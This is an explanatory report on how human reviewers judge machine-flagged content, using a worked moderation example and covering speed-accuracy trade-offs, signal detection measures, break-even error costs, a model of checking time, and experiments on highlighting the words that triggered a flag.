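# Speed and accuracy when people review machine-flagged content, and what explanations do to each

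## How flagged content reaches a human reviewer

When content moderation software flags an item as a possible rule violation, a human reviewer decides whether the flag was right. Reviewers of social media posts are called moderators. Large platforms divide the work this way because software can read every post but has tended to misjudge context, while people handle context better but cannot read everything. Banks, law firms and companies that run chatbots have similar review queues, in which a flag may point to an error instead of a broken rule.

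Decision time and accuracy describe how well reviewers do this job. Decision time is the time between an item appearing on the screen and the reviewer's decision. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match an agreed correct answer. The same person, given the same help, tends to make more errors when deciding faster, a pattern psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off.

### One post, from score to decision

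Suppose a town holds a meeting about newcomers from the fictional country of Norland, and someone posts: "Old Harker says Norlanders are rats and they'll strip the town bare. Somebody had to say it." The platform forbids comparing people to animals because of their nationality, but lets users quote such comparisons to report or condemn them.

A classifier, which is a model that has learned from earlier decisions, gives the Harker post a score of 0.71. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 71 of every 100 posts with that score break the rule. A second program then compares the score with two thresholds. It deletes posts that score above 0.95 without human review and takes no action on posts that score below 0.30. Posts in between, including the Harker post, go into a queue for a moderator.

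The numbers are invented, but the process is standard. *How enforcement technology works* (2022), from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes a model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and separate enforcement software that deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a review team. Meta (2020) said it reserved automatic removal for cases in which the system is "near-certain". If the platform lowered the threshold for automatic removal to 0.70, the review queue would shrink and the Harker post would be removed at once, but so would every other post that scores 0.71, and 29 in 100 of those are harmless.

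How often software can be near-certain depends heavily on the rule. In Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the European Union from January to June 2025, automation accounts for about 99% of spam removals, 49% of removals for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying, and 11% for violence and incitement. This order makes sense because spam is repetitive, while a threat can use exactly the same words as a joke between friends.

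### Hard cases, most of them violations

Because of the thresholds, software handles the clear cases and moderators get the rest. According to Meta's account of how it ranks content for review, most posts either clearly break the rules or clearly don't, and people review those whose sentiment is unclear, whose language is complex or whose images depend on context.

A queue of uncertain posts can still contain more violations than harmless posts. If 1,000 posts in the band between 0.30 and 0.95 have an average score of 0.65, about 650 of them are violations, and a moderator who removed them all without reading would be right about 65% of the time. Two of Meta's practices raise the share of violations further. Meta ranks the queue partly by how likely each item is to break a rule (severity and speed of spread are the other main factors). EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts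 takedown errors, removals* notes that Meta also uses large language models to take items out of the queue when it is sure they are harmless.

Queues filled by people's complaints can look quite different. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received about 654,000 notices from EU users alleging that something was illegal. It applied the original decision to duplicates and reviewed the rest manually. About 19% of the notices led to a removal or restriction. Notices from trusted flaggers, the organisations that national regulators recognise as experts in illegal content, led to removal far more often, in 317 of 401 cases (79%). However, that count leaves out another 339 notices, for Facebook or Instagram, that led to nothing. A moderator moving between these queues would need a different level of suspicion, and a screen design that works for one may not work for another.

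### Who pays for each kind of error

The only mistake a moderator can make with the Harker post is to leave it up, because its last sentence endorses the slur and so breaks the rule. That would be a false negative, which means judging a violation harmless, and it would mostly harm the Norlanders who read the post. If the last sentence were "I walked out" instead, the post would be a report of something ugly, which the rule allows. Removing it would then be a false positive, which means judging a harmless item a violation. The author would lose the post and might receive a penalty on the account, and the town would lose a record of its own meeting.

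Wrongful removals are easier to notice than missed violations, because an author whose post disappears has a reason to complain, while a reader who scrolls past a slur often doesn't. A violation that nobody flags never appears in the review queue.

Meta's own figures suggest that neither error is rare. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines enforcement precision as the percentage of correct removals out of all removals. At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about one Facebook removal in eleven was a mistake. The rate also varies. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) acknowledges that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

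The best public figure for missed violations is recall, the share of actual violations that a system catches. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected what eight platforms told the EU about their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52, which would mean that its systems missed nearly half the violations. It also reported an accuracy of 1.00, which is possible because harmless posts so heavily outnumber violations that a system can miss half the violations and still be right about nearly every post. These figures may be unreliable, though. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for user content, and Trujillo and colleagues found inconsistent or incomplete data from every platform.

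Appeals provide further evidence of false positives. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that by February 2026 users had contested 165 million decisions through EU platforms' internal complaint systems, and that the platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, overturned 52% of the removals whose content it could review between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case.

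### What the screen can show

So far, the moderator has seen only the post. A platform can add several kinds of help, and each changes how the Harker post looks to the moderator.

| Help | What the moderator sees |
| --- | --- |
| Highlight | A coloured span over "Norlanders are rats" |
| Rule tag | The label "target" on "Norlanders" and "dehumanising comparison" on "are rats" |
| Generic policy text | "Users may not compare people to animals on the ground of nationality. Quoting in order to report or condemn is permitted." |
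| Free-text rationale | "The post repeats a comparison of Norlanders to rats and endorses it, so the exception for quotation does not apply." |
| Cited evidence | The claim of endorsement, with links to "Somebody had to say it" and to the author's later reply in the thread: "He's right and you know it." |

The highlight draws attention to the slur, which the moderator would probably have spotted anyway. The last sentence settles the case, but the highlight would look the same if that sentence were "I walked out." Rule tags would not change either, although they show which parts of the rule the machine has matched. The generic policy text mentions the exception for quotation, but the moderator has to work out whether it applies. The text is also the same for every item, so an experienced moderator may stop reading it.

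The rationale saves the moderator that work, but it is longer than the post and could be wrong. Cited evidence lets the moderator check the rationale, but it adds more reading and, in this case, brings in information from outside the post.

Facebook's moderators may already have a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, depending on the region, and tooltips that define certain words. Language models have made more elaborate explanations easier to produce. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that pick out problem passages, point to the relevant policy clause and draft a justification. One of these systems was inconsistent in its final verdicts but good at defining key terms and finding the problem text, which is an argument for letting such a model assist moderators before letting it replace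 them. Kath and colleagues say the purpose is to make decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, but whether the help does all three at once has to be tested.

### How much work there is, and how long it takes

In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of user content in the EU, excluding advertisements and Marketplace listings. Automation removed 19.3 million of them. A person presumably had a part in the other removals, which number about 4.5 million, or roughly 25,000 a day. Moderators must have made more decisions than that, because the total excludes posts they reviewed and left alone.

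The automated share is larger still on TikTok, which removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

TikTok's removal counts show very little about how long moderators take to decide, because moderators also watch videos that stay up and handle appeals. Dividing the roughly 6 million removals that involved a person among the moderators gives about 13 each per working day, or more than half an hour per removal, which is hardly believable for short videos.

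The times that platforms report to the EU don't show how long moderators take to decide. Facebook's median for acting on an EU user's notice of illegal content was 9.2 hours. According to Social Media Today's account of its hate speech report for the second half of 2025, TikTok reviewed 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours. These turnaround times start when the notice arrives and include time in the queue, so a platform could halve them by hiring more people, even if no moderator decided faster. Measuring decision time requires a platform's own logs or experiments.

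In June 2026, Meta said that AI did half of its content review and that the share would grow by the end of the year (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people would still make "the most complex, high-impact decisions", including final decisions on appeals over disabled accounts.

Meta and its employees disagree about how well the new systems work. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees described them as poor at nuance, especially outside English, and too quick to remove posts. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Either way, the easy items are leaving the human queue, so designers will learn less and less about the job from studies that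 give reviewers many obvious cases.

### Where the law requires a person

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), its main law on online platforms, does not generally require a person to review a post before a platform removes it. It does require platforms to disclose their use of automation. When a user challenges a decision through a platform's internal complaint system, Article 20 requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide the complaint "solely on the basis of automated means" (Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the text).

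Requiring supervision is less strict than requiring a fresh human judgment on each complaint. The wording appears to allow software to draft a decision and a member of staff to approve it. A reviewer who accepted every draft, right or wrong, might satisfy the letter of the article while providing no safeguard. Some companies promise more. Automattic's *Digital Services Act* page for Tumblr, the blogging site it owns, commits the company to having a person review every user report and every appeal.

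### The same structure elsewhere

Much of this also applies outside content moderation. A bank's software flags a payment, and an analyst decides whether it is fraud. A checking tool marks a citation in a court filing as possibly invented, and a lawyer or clerk looks it up. A monitoring model flags a chatbot's answer as harmful or unsupported, and someone reads the conversation. Moderation also adds to the review queues of other organizations. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

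These queues differ in what share of flags are correct, how serious errors are, and how long the items are. Length probably matters a good deal in choosing how to help reviewers. Finding the relevant passage in a forty-page filing may take longer than judging it, so a highlight should save more time there than in a two-sentence post.

Designers of such a screen need to know whether help can improve reviewers' speed or accuracy without harming the other. Small effects matter at this scale. Saving one second on each of Facebook's 4.5 million removals by human reviewers would save about 1,240 hours of work in half a year, and one extra error per hundred would add about 45,000 wrong decisions.

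## Measuring speed and accuracy together

Suppose a platform adds highlights to its review screen, and average decision time falls from 30 seconds to 10 while accuracy falls from 89% to 82%. The highlights may be misleading moderators, or they may be good highlights and the moderators may have started to hurry. Either explanation fits the averages, because each average depends on both how hard the task is and how careful the moderators chose to be.

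### Hurrying and being helped

In psychologists' simple account of the speed–accuracy trade-off, a person gathers noisy evidence bit by bit and answers once it reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes answers slower but more often right, because more of the noise averages out and a stray piece of misleading evidence is less likely to settle the answer. When experiments push people to answer at different speeds, accuracy typically starts at chance for the fastest answers, then climbs steeply and flattens towards a ceiling as people take longer (Heitz, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, 2014).

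The invented figures below follow that shape.

| Decision time | Accuracy without highlights | Accuracy with highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 71% | 82% |
| 20 seconds | 84% | 91% |
| 30 seconds | 89% | 92% |

Without highlights, a moderator who speeds up from 30 seconds to 20 moves along one speed-accuracy curve, and accuracy drops from 89% to 84%. The highlights move the moderator to a better curve, where 20 seconds is enough for 91% accuracy. The moderators in the opening example also moved to a better curve, but they hurried so much that they ended up less accurate than before. The platform could fix that by asking them to slow down, and removing the highlights would be a mistake.

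If a new screen makes reviewers both faster and more accurate on the same kinds of item, hurrying can't be the explanation. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* (De Boeck and Jeon, 2019) describes models of test-taking that separate efficiency from caution in much the same way. Greater efficiency makes answers faster and more often correct, while greater caution makes them slower and more often correct. When one measure improves and the other gets worse, the averages alone can't show whether the screen changed reviewers' efficiency or only their caution.

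To compare screens, a researcher has to make people work at several speeds and trace the whole speed-accuracy curve for each screen. Telling people to be both quick and accurate doesn't work, because the two demands conflict and each person balances them differently. Deadlines work better, and Heitz notes that as few as three can be enough to describe a curve. Another method is to use a scoring system that favors speed or accuracy. In an early experiment by Fitts, people under speed pressure lost half a point for a correct answer that came too late and only a tenth of a point for a fast mistake. Fitts swapped the two penalties for people under accuracy pressure. A moderation team with a strict daily quota and rare quality checks works under something like the speed-pressure scheme.

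Speed-accuracy curves can differ in how fast accuracy rises and how high it gets. Heitz and a colleague gave people with high and low working memory deadlines of 200 to 700 milliseconds to name a letter surrounded by distracting letters. Both groups started at chance and reached about the same ceiling, but accuracy rose faster in the high-memory group. A highlight might similarly help a moderator reach the same answer sooner. Cited evidence could also raise the ceiling by supplying information that more time with the post would not, such as what the Harker post's author wrote later in the thread.

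These experiments mostly involve choices that take less than a second. De Boeck and Jeon doubt that a single process of gathering evidence can describe more complex tasks, and judging whether a post endorses a slur is surely one of them. The distinction between the curve and a person's place on it should still hold, but a moderator's curve may not be as smooth as the one in the table.

### Why slow decisions are often the wrong ones

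A platform can't reliably measure the speed-accuracy curve from the decision times in its logs instead of running an experiment. Hard items take longer and reviewers get them wrong more often, so logged accuracy often falls as decisions get slower, even when extra time helps reviewers.

In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) timed 1,854 American adults as they chose which of two invented social media posts was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Each person judged 15 pairs. Davidson made some pairs harder by putting the same slur in both posts, so that people had to weigh other things, such as the topic or the replies. People took about 31% longer on these pairs than on the rest. They were quickest when one post contained a racist slur and the other contained no slur, and took about 69% longer when neither contained a slur. The posts shared a format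 and differed only in details that Davidson controlled, so post length probably explains little of the difference in times.

The task had no correct answers, so Davidson's results can't show that the slow decisions were worse. Other studies come closer to testing this. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark for how well AI-generated videos obey physics, reports that human raters spent the longest on the videos they disagreed about most. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, a study from a Norwegian breast cancer screening trial, found that doctors reading ordinary mammograms spent a median of 48 seconds on cancers they missed and 32 seconds on healthy cases they correctly cleared. Haste doesn't seem to explain most of the misses, although in 10 of 50 the doctor spent less time than on a typical healthy case. The doctors spent the longest, 88 seconds or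 more, on the cancers they caught, so a long decision time didn't indicate error either.

De Boeck and Jeon found that fast answers are often the more accurate ones across many cognitive tests, even after accounting for the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person. The pattern weakens for harder questions and can reverse. Giving people more time still raises their accuracy. These findings are compatible because the time a person is allowed and the time they happen to take are different things.

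Suppose a moderator spends 10 seconds on each easy post and gets 95% of them right, and spends 40 seconds on each hard post and gets 70% right. The platform then relaxes its quota, and the moderator spends 50% longer on every post. Accuracy rises to 97% on easy posts and 76% on hard ones. Slowing down has improved accuracy on both kinds of post, but the slower decisions are still less accurate because they are the ones on hard posts. A manager who looked only at the log might conclude that moderators overthink, impose a 30-second limit, and reduce accuracy on hard posts.

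Logs can also mislead in the other direction. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether items were disinformation. They were right 74.1% of the time when they took longer than the median of 34 seconds, and 67.3% when they were faster. The paper gives this as a reason to consider forcing people to pause, but it didn't test forced pauses, and the slower judgments may have come from more conscientious people. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked entries that an AI had already filled in, and they took 55 seconds on average whether they were right or wrong. People who spent more time in total also changed more entries that had been correct. To find out how help affects speed and accuracy, a designer has to compare the same kinds of item, reviewed by similar people, with and without the help.

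### Two moderators with the same skill

Accuracy lumps false positives and false negatives together. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's skill from their readiness to call something a violation.

We can model a moderator as getting an impression, weak or strong, that each post breaks the rules. Violations give stronger impressions on average, but some harmless posts give stronger impressions than some violations. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If it is zero, the moderator can't tell violations from harmless posts. The criterion, written c, describes how strong the impression must be before the moderator removes the post. The best criterion depends on how common violations are and how bad it is to remove a harmless post or leave a violation up.

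Both come from two rates that a platform can measure. H is the share of violations that the moderator removes, and F is the share of harmless posts that the moderator also removes. Then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)],

where Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative c means that the moderator removes posts on relatively weak evidence.

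Suppose Ana removes 84% of violations and 16% of harmless posts, and Ben removes 93% and 31%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they are equally good at telling violations from harmless posts. Ana's criterion is 0 and Ben's is about −0.5. In a queue where 65% of posts are violations, like the invented one in the previous section, Ben is slightly more accurate, at 85% to Ana's 84%. If only 19% are violations, roughly the share of EU notices that led Facebook to act, Ana's accuracy stays at 84% but Ben's falls to 74%. Ben needs a different criterion for that queue, and training him to recognise violations wouldn't change the one he uses.

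AI help can shift people's criterion, which is how readily they say something is present, without the shift showing in average speed or accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others saw evidence to explore but no recommendation. People with a plain recommendation decided in 28.9 seconds on average, against 48.5 seconds for those who explored the evidence, and the designs did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or d′. But all three designs that included a recommendation lowered people's criterion compared with having no AI, so they were readier to say that a theme was present. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not have this effect. Greater knowledge of the task improved d′ but did not protect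 against the shift.

Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, and it would be worrying in a murder investigation. It is less clear whether it does harm in general. People in their experiment seem to have been very reluctant to say yes to begin with, so a lower criterion may have brought them closer to a sensible balance. A platform would have to know how much harm each kind of error does before it could decide whether the bias is a problem.

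The same analysis works for a reviewer's response to advice. Here the skill is telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and the criterion is the reviewer's general readiness to accept it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the combined accuracy of person and machine, assuming they make mistakes independently. For example, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time alone might, when the machine disagrees, accept 60% of its correct advice and 30% of its incorrect advice. If the same reviewer became more trusting and accepted 90% and 70%, their ability to tell good advice from bad would be almost unchanged. The extra trust would raise combined accuracy from 88% to 91% if the machine is right 90% of the time, but lower it from 81% to 76% if the machine is right only 70% of the time.

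### What an error would have to cost

When help makes reviewers faster and less accurate, someone has to decide whether the time is worth the errors. It is easiest to begin with two differences, both measured against the old screen. Time saved per item is the average decision time without the help minus the average with it. Extra errors per item is the error rate with the help minus the error rate without it. The break-even error cost is the first divided by the second:

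break-even error cost = time saved per item ÷ extra errors per item.

Suppose a new screen cuts decision time from 40 seconds to 30 and raises the error rate from 10% to 12%. It saves 10 seconds per post and adds 0.02 errors per post, so it is worth using if the average error is less harmful than the loss of 500 seconds of staff time, a little over eight minutes. Suppose also that a member of staff takes 15 minutes to sort out an error, but only half of all errors ever come to light. The platform then loses an average of seven and a half minutes per error, so the screen is just worth using by that measure. However, that measure leaves out the harm that undetected errors do to other people, including the Norlanders who read the slurs that stay up.

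Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, proposes this measure for AI assistance in general in *Counting the Bandages*. It comes from health economics, where analysts divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings. Lijo leaves readers to decide how many minutes an error should count for in their own work. In one example, Lijo applies the measure to a published experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task that the experimenters had chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but their accuracy was 60.0% rather than 84.5%. The break-even point is about 47 minutes per error, which is longer than the whole task took without GPT-4.

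*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Skill Tagging Speed but Degrades Accuracy* (2024) found a similar result when people labelled problems with the skills they require. AI recommendations cut the time per problem from 44 seconds to 23.5, but accuracy fell from 0.176 to 0.115. Dividing the 20.5 seconds saved by the 0.061 extra errors gives about five and a half minutes saved per extra error, so the recommendations are worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth less than that much time. Accuracy was so low in both groups, though, that whether either set of labels is usable matters more than this trade-off.

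If help slows reviewers down but prevents errors, the break-even figure is the added time divided by the number of errors prevented, and the help is worthwhile when avoiding one error is worth more than that much time. If help improves one measure without harming the other, the calculation is unnecessary. The ratio is unstable when the difference in errors is close to zero, since a few decisions either way can change it from minutes to days. A report should therefore always give the differences in time and errors alongside the ratio.

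A single break-even figure also gives every error the same weight. Suppose a new screen leads to 20 fewer missed violations and 20 more wrongful removals per 1,000 posts. The total number of errors hasn't changed, so any time saved looks like a pure gain. But if each wrongful removal counts as 30 minutes lost and each missed violation as 10, the shift in errors adds a loss of 400 minutes per 1,000 posts, or 24 seconds per post. A screen that saves 10 seconds per post is then 14 seconds per post worse overall. If the two weights are swapped, it is 34 seconds per post better.

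### Information per second

Some researchers combine speed and accuracy into a single score. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019) uses the information transfer rate, which is the amount of information a person's answers carry about the label, divided by the average time per answer.

The amount of information here is the mutual information, measured in bits. If half the posts in a queue are violations, a reviewer who is always right supplies one bit per post and a reviewer who flips a coin supplies none. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time, with errors spread evenly over both kinds of post, supplies about 0.53 bits per post. At 20 seconds per post, that is 0.027 bits per second.

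Schmidt and Biessmann tested two methods of highlighting words by having crowdworkers sort film reviews and book descriptions into categories. With the better method, the rate of information about the correct label rose from 0.028 to 0.060 bits per second for film reviews and from 0.165 to 0.197 for book descriptions. The score is useful for comparing methods on the same texts and task, and *More Than Words* (2021) later used it to compare ways of explaining text classifiers.

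Schmidt and Biessmann's main version of the score, however, measures information about the model's prediction, because they wanted to know how well the highlights conveyed it. By that version, the rate for film reviews rose from 0.020 to 0.072. With highlights, then, people's answers carried more information about the model's prediction than about the truth, which Schmidt and Biessmann take as a sign of too much trust. A designer who used the main version to choose a review screen could pick the one that most often led reviewers to repeat the model's mistakes.

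Even the version of the information transfer rate that uses correct labels has a built-in trade-off between time and errors. Suppose one reviewer takes 20 seconds per post and is right 90% of the time, while another takes 8 seconds and is right 80% of the time. The faster reviewer supplies only 0.28 bits per post but has the higher rate, 0.035 bits per second against 0.027. The slower reviewer spends 12 more seconds per post and makes 0.1 fewer errors per post, so the two are equally good if an error is as bad as losing two minutes (12 seconds divided by 0.1). If an error is as bad as losing an hour, the slower reviewer is far better, but the information transfer rate still ranks the faster one first.

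The score also doesn't distinguish missed violations from wrongful removals. If half the queue is violations and two moderators work at the same speed, one who misses 20% of violations and wrongly removes 5% of harmless posts gets the same score as one who misses 5% and wrongly removes 20%. A moderator who got every post wrong would also score as well as one who got every post right, because reversing the wrong answers would give the right ones.

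A common shortcut makes this worse by calculating the rate from overall accuracy alone. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* points out that the shortcut assumes errors are equally likely for every answer, which isn't true of a moderator like Ben. The inverse efficiency score, an older measure, divides the average time for correct answers by the share of answers that are correct. *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* calls it arbitrary because it has the same weighting problem. For a review screen, the two error rates and the decision time are more informative than any of these scores.

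### How long a reviewer should check

All these measures describe what has already happened. Lijo also offers a model of how a sensible reviewer would divide time between checking an item and moving on to the next. The model helps explain why some kinds of help improve both speed and accuracy, while others improve one but worsen the other.

In the model, a machine produces a draft, and a reviewer looks for an error in it. For a flagged post, the draft would be the machine's verdict. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

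1 − exp(−V/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With κ = 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes and 86% within 10. This is the same kind of curve as in the speed experiments, steep at first and then flat. Help that lowers κ gives the reviewer a steeper curve, and V is the reviewer's place on it.

Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error. An error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair, and one that gets through costs c minutes later on. One more minute of checking is worthwhile if the saving it can be expected to bring is more than a minute. That saving is the chance that an error exists and is still hidden, q·exp(−V/κ), times the chance of finding it in the next minute, roughly 1/κ, times the amount saved by finding it, c − R. The reviewer should stop when the product has fallen to exactly one minute,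 which gives

V = κ · ln(q/q†), with q† = κ/(c − R).

If q is below q†, the reviewer shouldn't check. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, so an error that gets through takes ten hours to put right. Then q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table also shows what happens if better help halves κ.

| Machine's error rate (q) | Checking time, κ = 5 | Errors that get through | Checking time, κ = 2.5 | Errors that get through |
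| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | none | 0.50% | 0.4 min | 0.42% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 2.1 min | 0.42% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 7.9 min | 0.42% |
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 10.7 min | 0.42% |

In the error columns, the same share of errors gets through whether the machine is wrong 1% of the time or 30%, because a sensible reviewer checks less when the machine is better. Cutting the machine's error rate from 30% to 10% saves five and a half minutes per draft but does not improve the quality of the final product.

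Making checking easier (lowering κ) improves quality but doesn't always save time. When the machine is wrong 10% of the time, halving κ cuts checking time by more than four minutes and halves the errors that get through. But when the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, halving κ makes checking take longer, because a check that was barely worth doing becomes clearly worthwhile. With these numbers, halving κ saves time only when the machine's error rate is above about 2.3%.

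Now suppose the help doesn't change κ and only makes the machine seem more reliable. The machine is wrong 10% of the time, but the reviewer believes it is wrong 1% of the time. The reviewer checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85%. This saves about 12 minutes per draft, including time no longer spent on repairs, but dealing with the extra errors turns that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. The misplaced trust would save time overall only if each error took less than about 160 minutes to deal with, and here each takes 600. Underestimating the machine does much less harm. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes per draft.

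A link that takes a moderator straight to the author's reply in the Harker thread should lower κ. A badge that reads "97% accurate" can only change the moderator's belief about q, which is helpful if the figure holds for the posts in this queue and harmful otherwise. A confident written reason could lower κ by pointing to the decisive words and also change the moderator's belief about q by sounding as if somebody had already checked.

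This is one author's model, and Lijo has tested parts of it only on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, checked short briefs containing nine financial figures. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each uncaught error as 600. When 30% of the briefs contained an error and Lijo told the reviewer so, it let none through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 briefs and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the 40. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, so errors got through only when it hadn't looked up such a line.

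The formula for checking time fit the experiment less well. The reviewer almost always looked up nothing or everything, with hardly any of the gradual increase the model predicts. Nine lookups were also enough to find every error, whereas in the model some always stay hidden. The exact results in the table depend on the assumed detection curve, and with other curves the share of errors that get through is not constant. The conclusion that too much trust can't slow the work or reduce its errors holds for any detection curve, provided the reviewer checks for as long as seems best. The model also leaves out false alarms, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who overturns a correct flag. The prediction that matters most to a designer is that making outputs easier to check reduces both errors and total time, and Lijo lists it as untested.

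## Highlighting the words that triggered the flag

Highlighting the words that triggered a flag is the simplest way to try to make the flag easier to check. It shows moderators where to look without adding anything to read, so it should reduce searching time but leave them as much time to think. In experiments, people shown highlights have often decided faster but have rarely been more accurate, and they have sometimes missed things they would otherwise have caught.

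Highlights seem to change how people read. *Designing for Understanding* (2026), an eye-tracking study of privacy policies, found that readers looked at the text for an average of 6.2 seconds when it had highlights and 8.0 seconds when it was plain. Reading times varied enormously, though, and reading less helps only if people skip unimportant text.

### How software chooses the words

Many systems use attribution scores, which estimate how much each word contributed to a classifier's output. One way to get them is to remove words and see how the output changes. Suppose the Harker post's score drops from 0.71 to 0.25 without "rats", but only to 0.69 without "Somebody had to say it." The screen would then highlight "rats" and leave the decisive last sentence unmarked. The popular tools LIME and SHAP both alter the input in roughly this way. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box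 Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), LIME marked only the ten most influential words while SHAP gave every word a score, so reviewers using the same classifier can see few or many words highlighted depending on the tool.

Attribution scores describe the classifier, which may have learned a misleading pattern. If most posts about Norlanders in its training data were hateful, it may treat the word "Norlanders" as evidence of hate, and the screen will highlight the word even in a recipe for Norlander soup.

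A keyword list is cruder because the software marks every listed word wherever it appears, so "rats" is highlighted even in a post about pest control. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attributes the high error rates of word filters to their inability to interpret context. Highlights from a list have the same weakness, although a person still makes the decision.

A large language model can use the whole post to decide which passage matters. Marking that passage is difficult partly because the model generates new text and has no built-in way to point to existing text. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) describes the usual workarounds. The model can copy the whole text with tags around the relevant spans, give the positions of each span's first and last characters, or quote each span so that ordinary software can search for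 it.

All of these methods can go wrong. Models tend to correct typing errors as they copy, so a quotation of a misspelled slur may match nothing in the post. If "rats" appears four times, a quotation doesn't show which one it refers to. Models are also bad at counting characters. Copying with tags was the most reliable method across the four tasks that Semin and colleagues tried, but it gets expensive for long documents. They also built a method that only lets the model quote words that occur together in the original, which guarantees that the highlighted words are in the post, though they may still be the wrong ones.

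*Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) reports that some models gave incorrectly formatted output for as many as 116 of 186 samples. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), which tests how well software marks unsupported statements in AI-written text, reports more encouraging results. A prompted language model marked at least part of 74.9% of the 10,066 spans that human annotators had marked. Another model, GPT-5.4, attributed 64% of the misses to annotator mistakes. If that is right, about 900 real errors were left without a highlight.

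The edges of the highlights were less reliable. When the detector marked too much, it included an average of 23 extra words, more than the whole Harker post. People also disagree about edges. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found that language models agreed only moderately with skilled human annotators but made errors at about the same rate as skilled crowdworkers.

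### A test with toxic comments

The most direct test of highlights in moderation predates these models. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) recruited 480 crowdworkers in August 2018 and had each judge 48 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. A separate group of 54 people had rated each comment, and the crowdworkers guessed what share of that group had found it toxic (under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more). Each guess could therefore be checked against a definite answer, even though toxicity is subjective.

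The highlights came from two neural networks. One selected words, and the other used only those words to predict how toxic the comment was. Training pushed the first network to select everything toxic, so that the remaining words would look harmless. If the model rated a comment as harmless, it usually highlighted nothing.

Carton and colleagues deliberately chose comments on which the model was wrong half the time, because they wanted to test whether highlights help people overrule a bad prediction. With a very accurate model, people could have improved just by agreeing with it. Measured against the new group's opinions, the model was right only 37.5% of the time, less than the planned 50%. They warned participants in the instructions that the model was "not entirely reliable".

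Each of the six versions of the screen had 80 users.

| What people saw | Seconds per comment | Correct | Too low | Too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comment only | 10.16 | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Highlights | 9.75 | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% |
| Prediction | 11.87 | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% |
| Prediction and highlights | 9.95 | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% |
| Prediction and the single most toxic passage | 10.65 | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% |
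| Prediction and listed keywords | 9.88 | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% |

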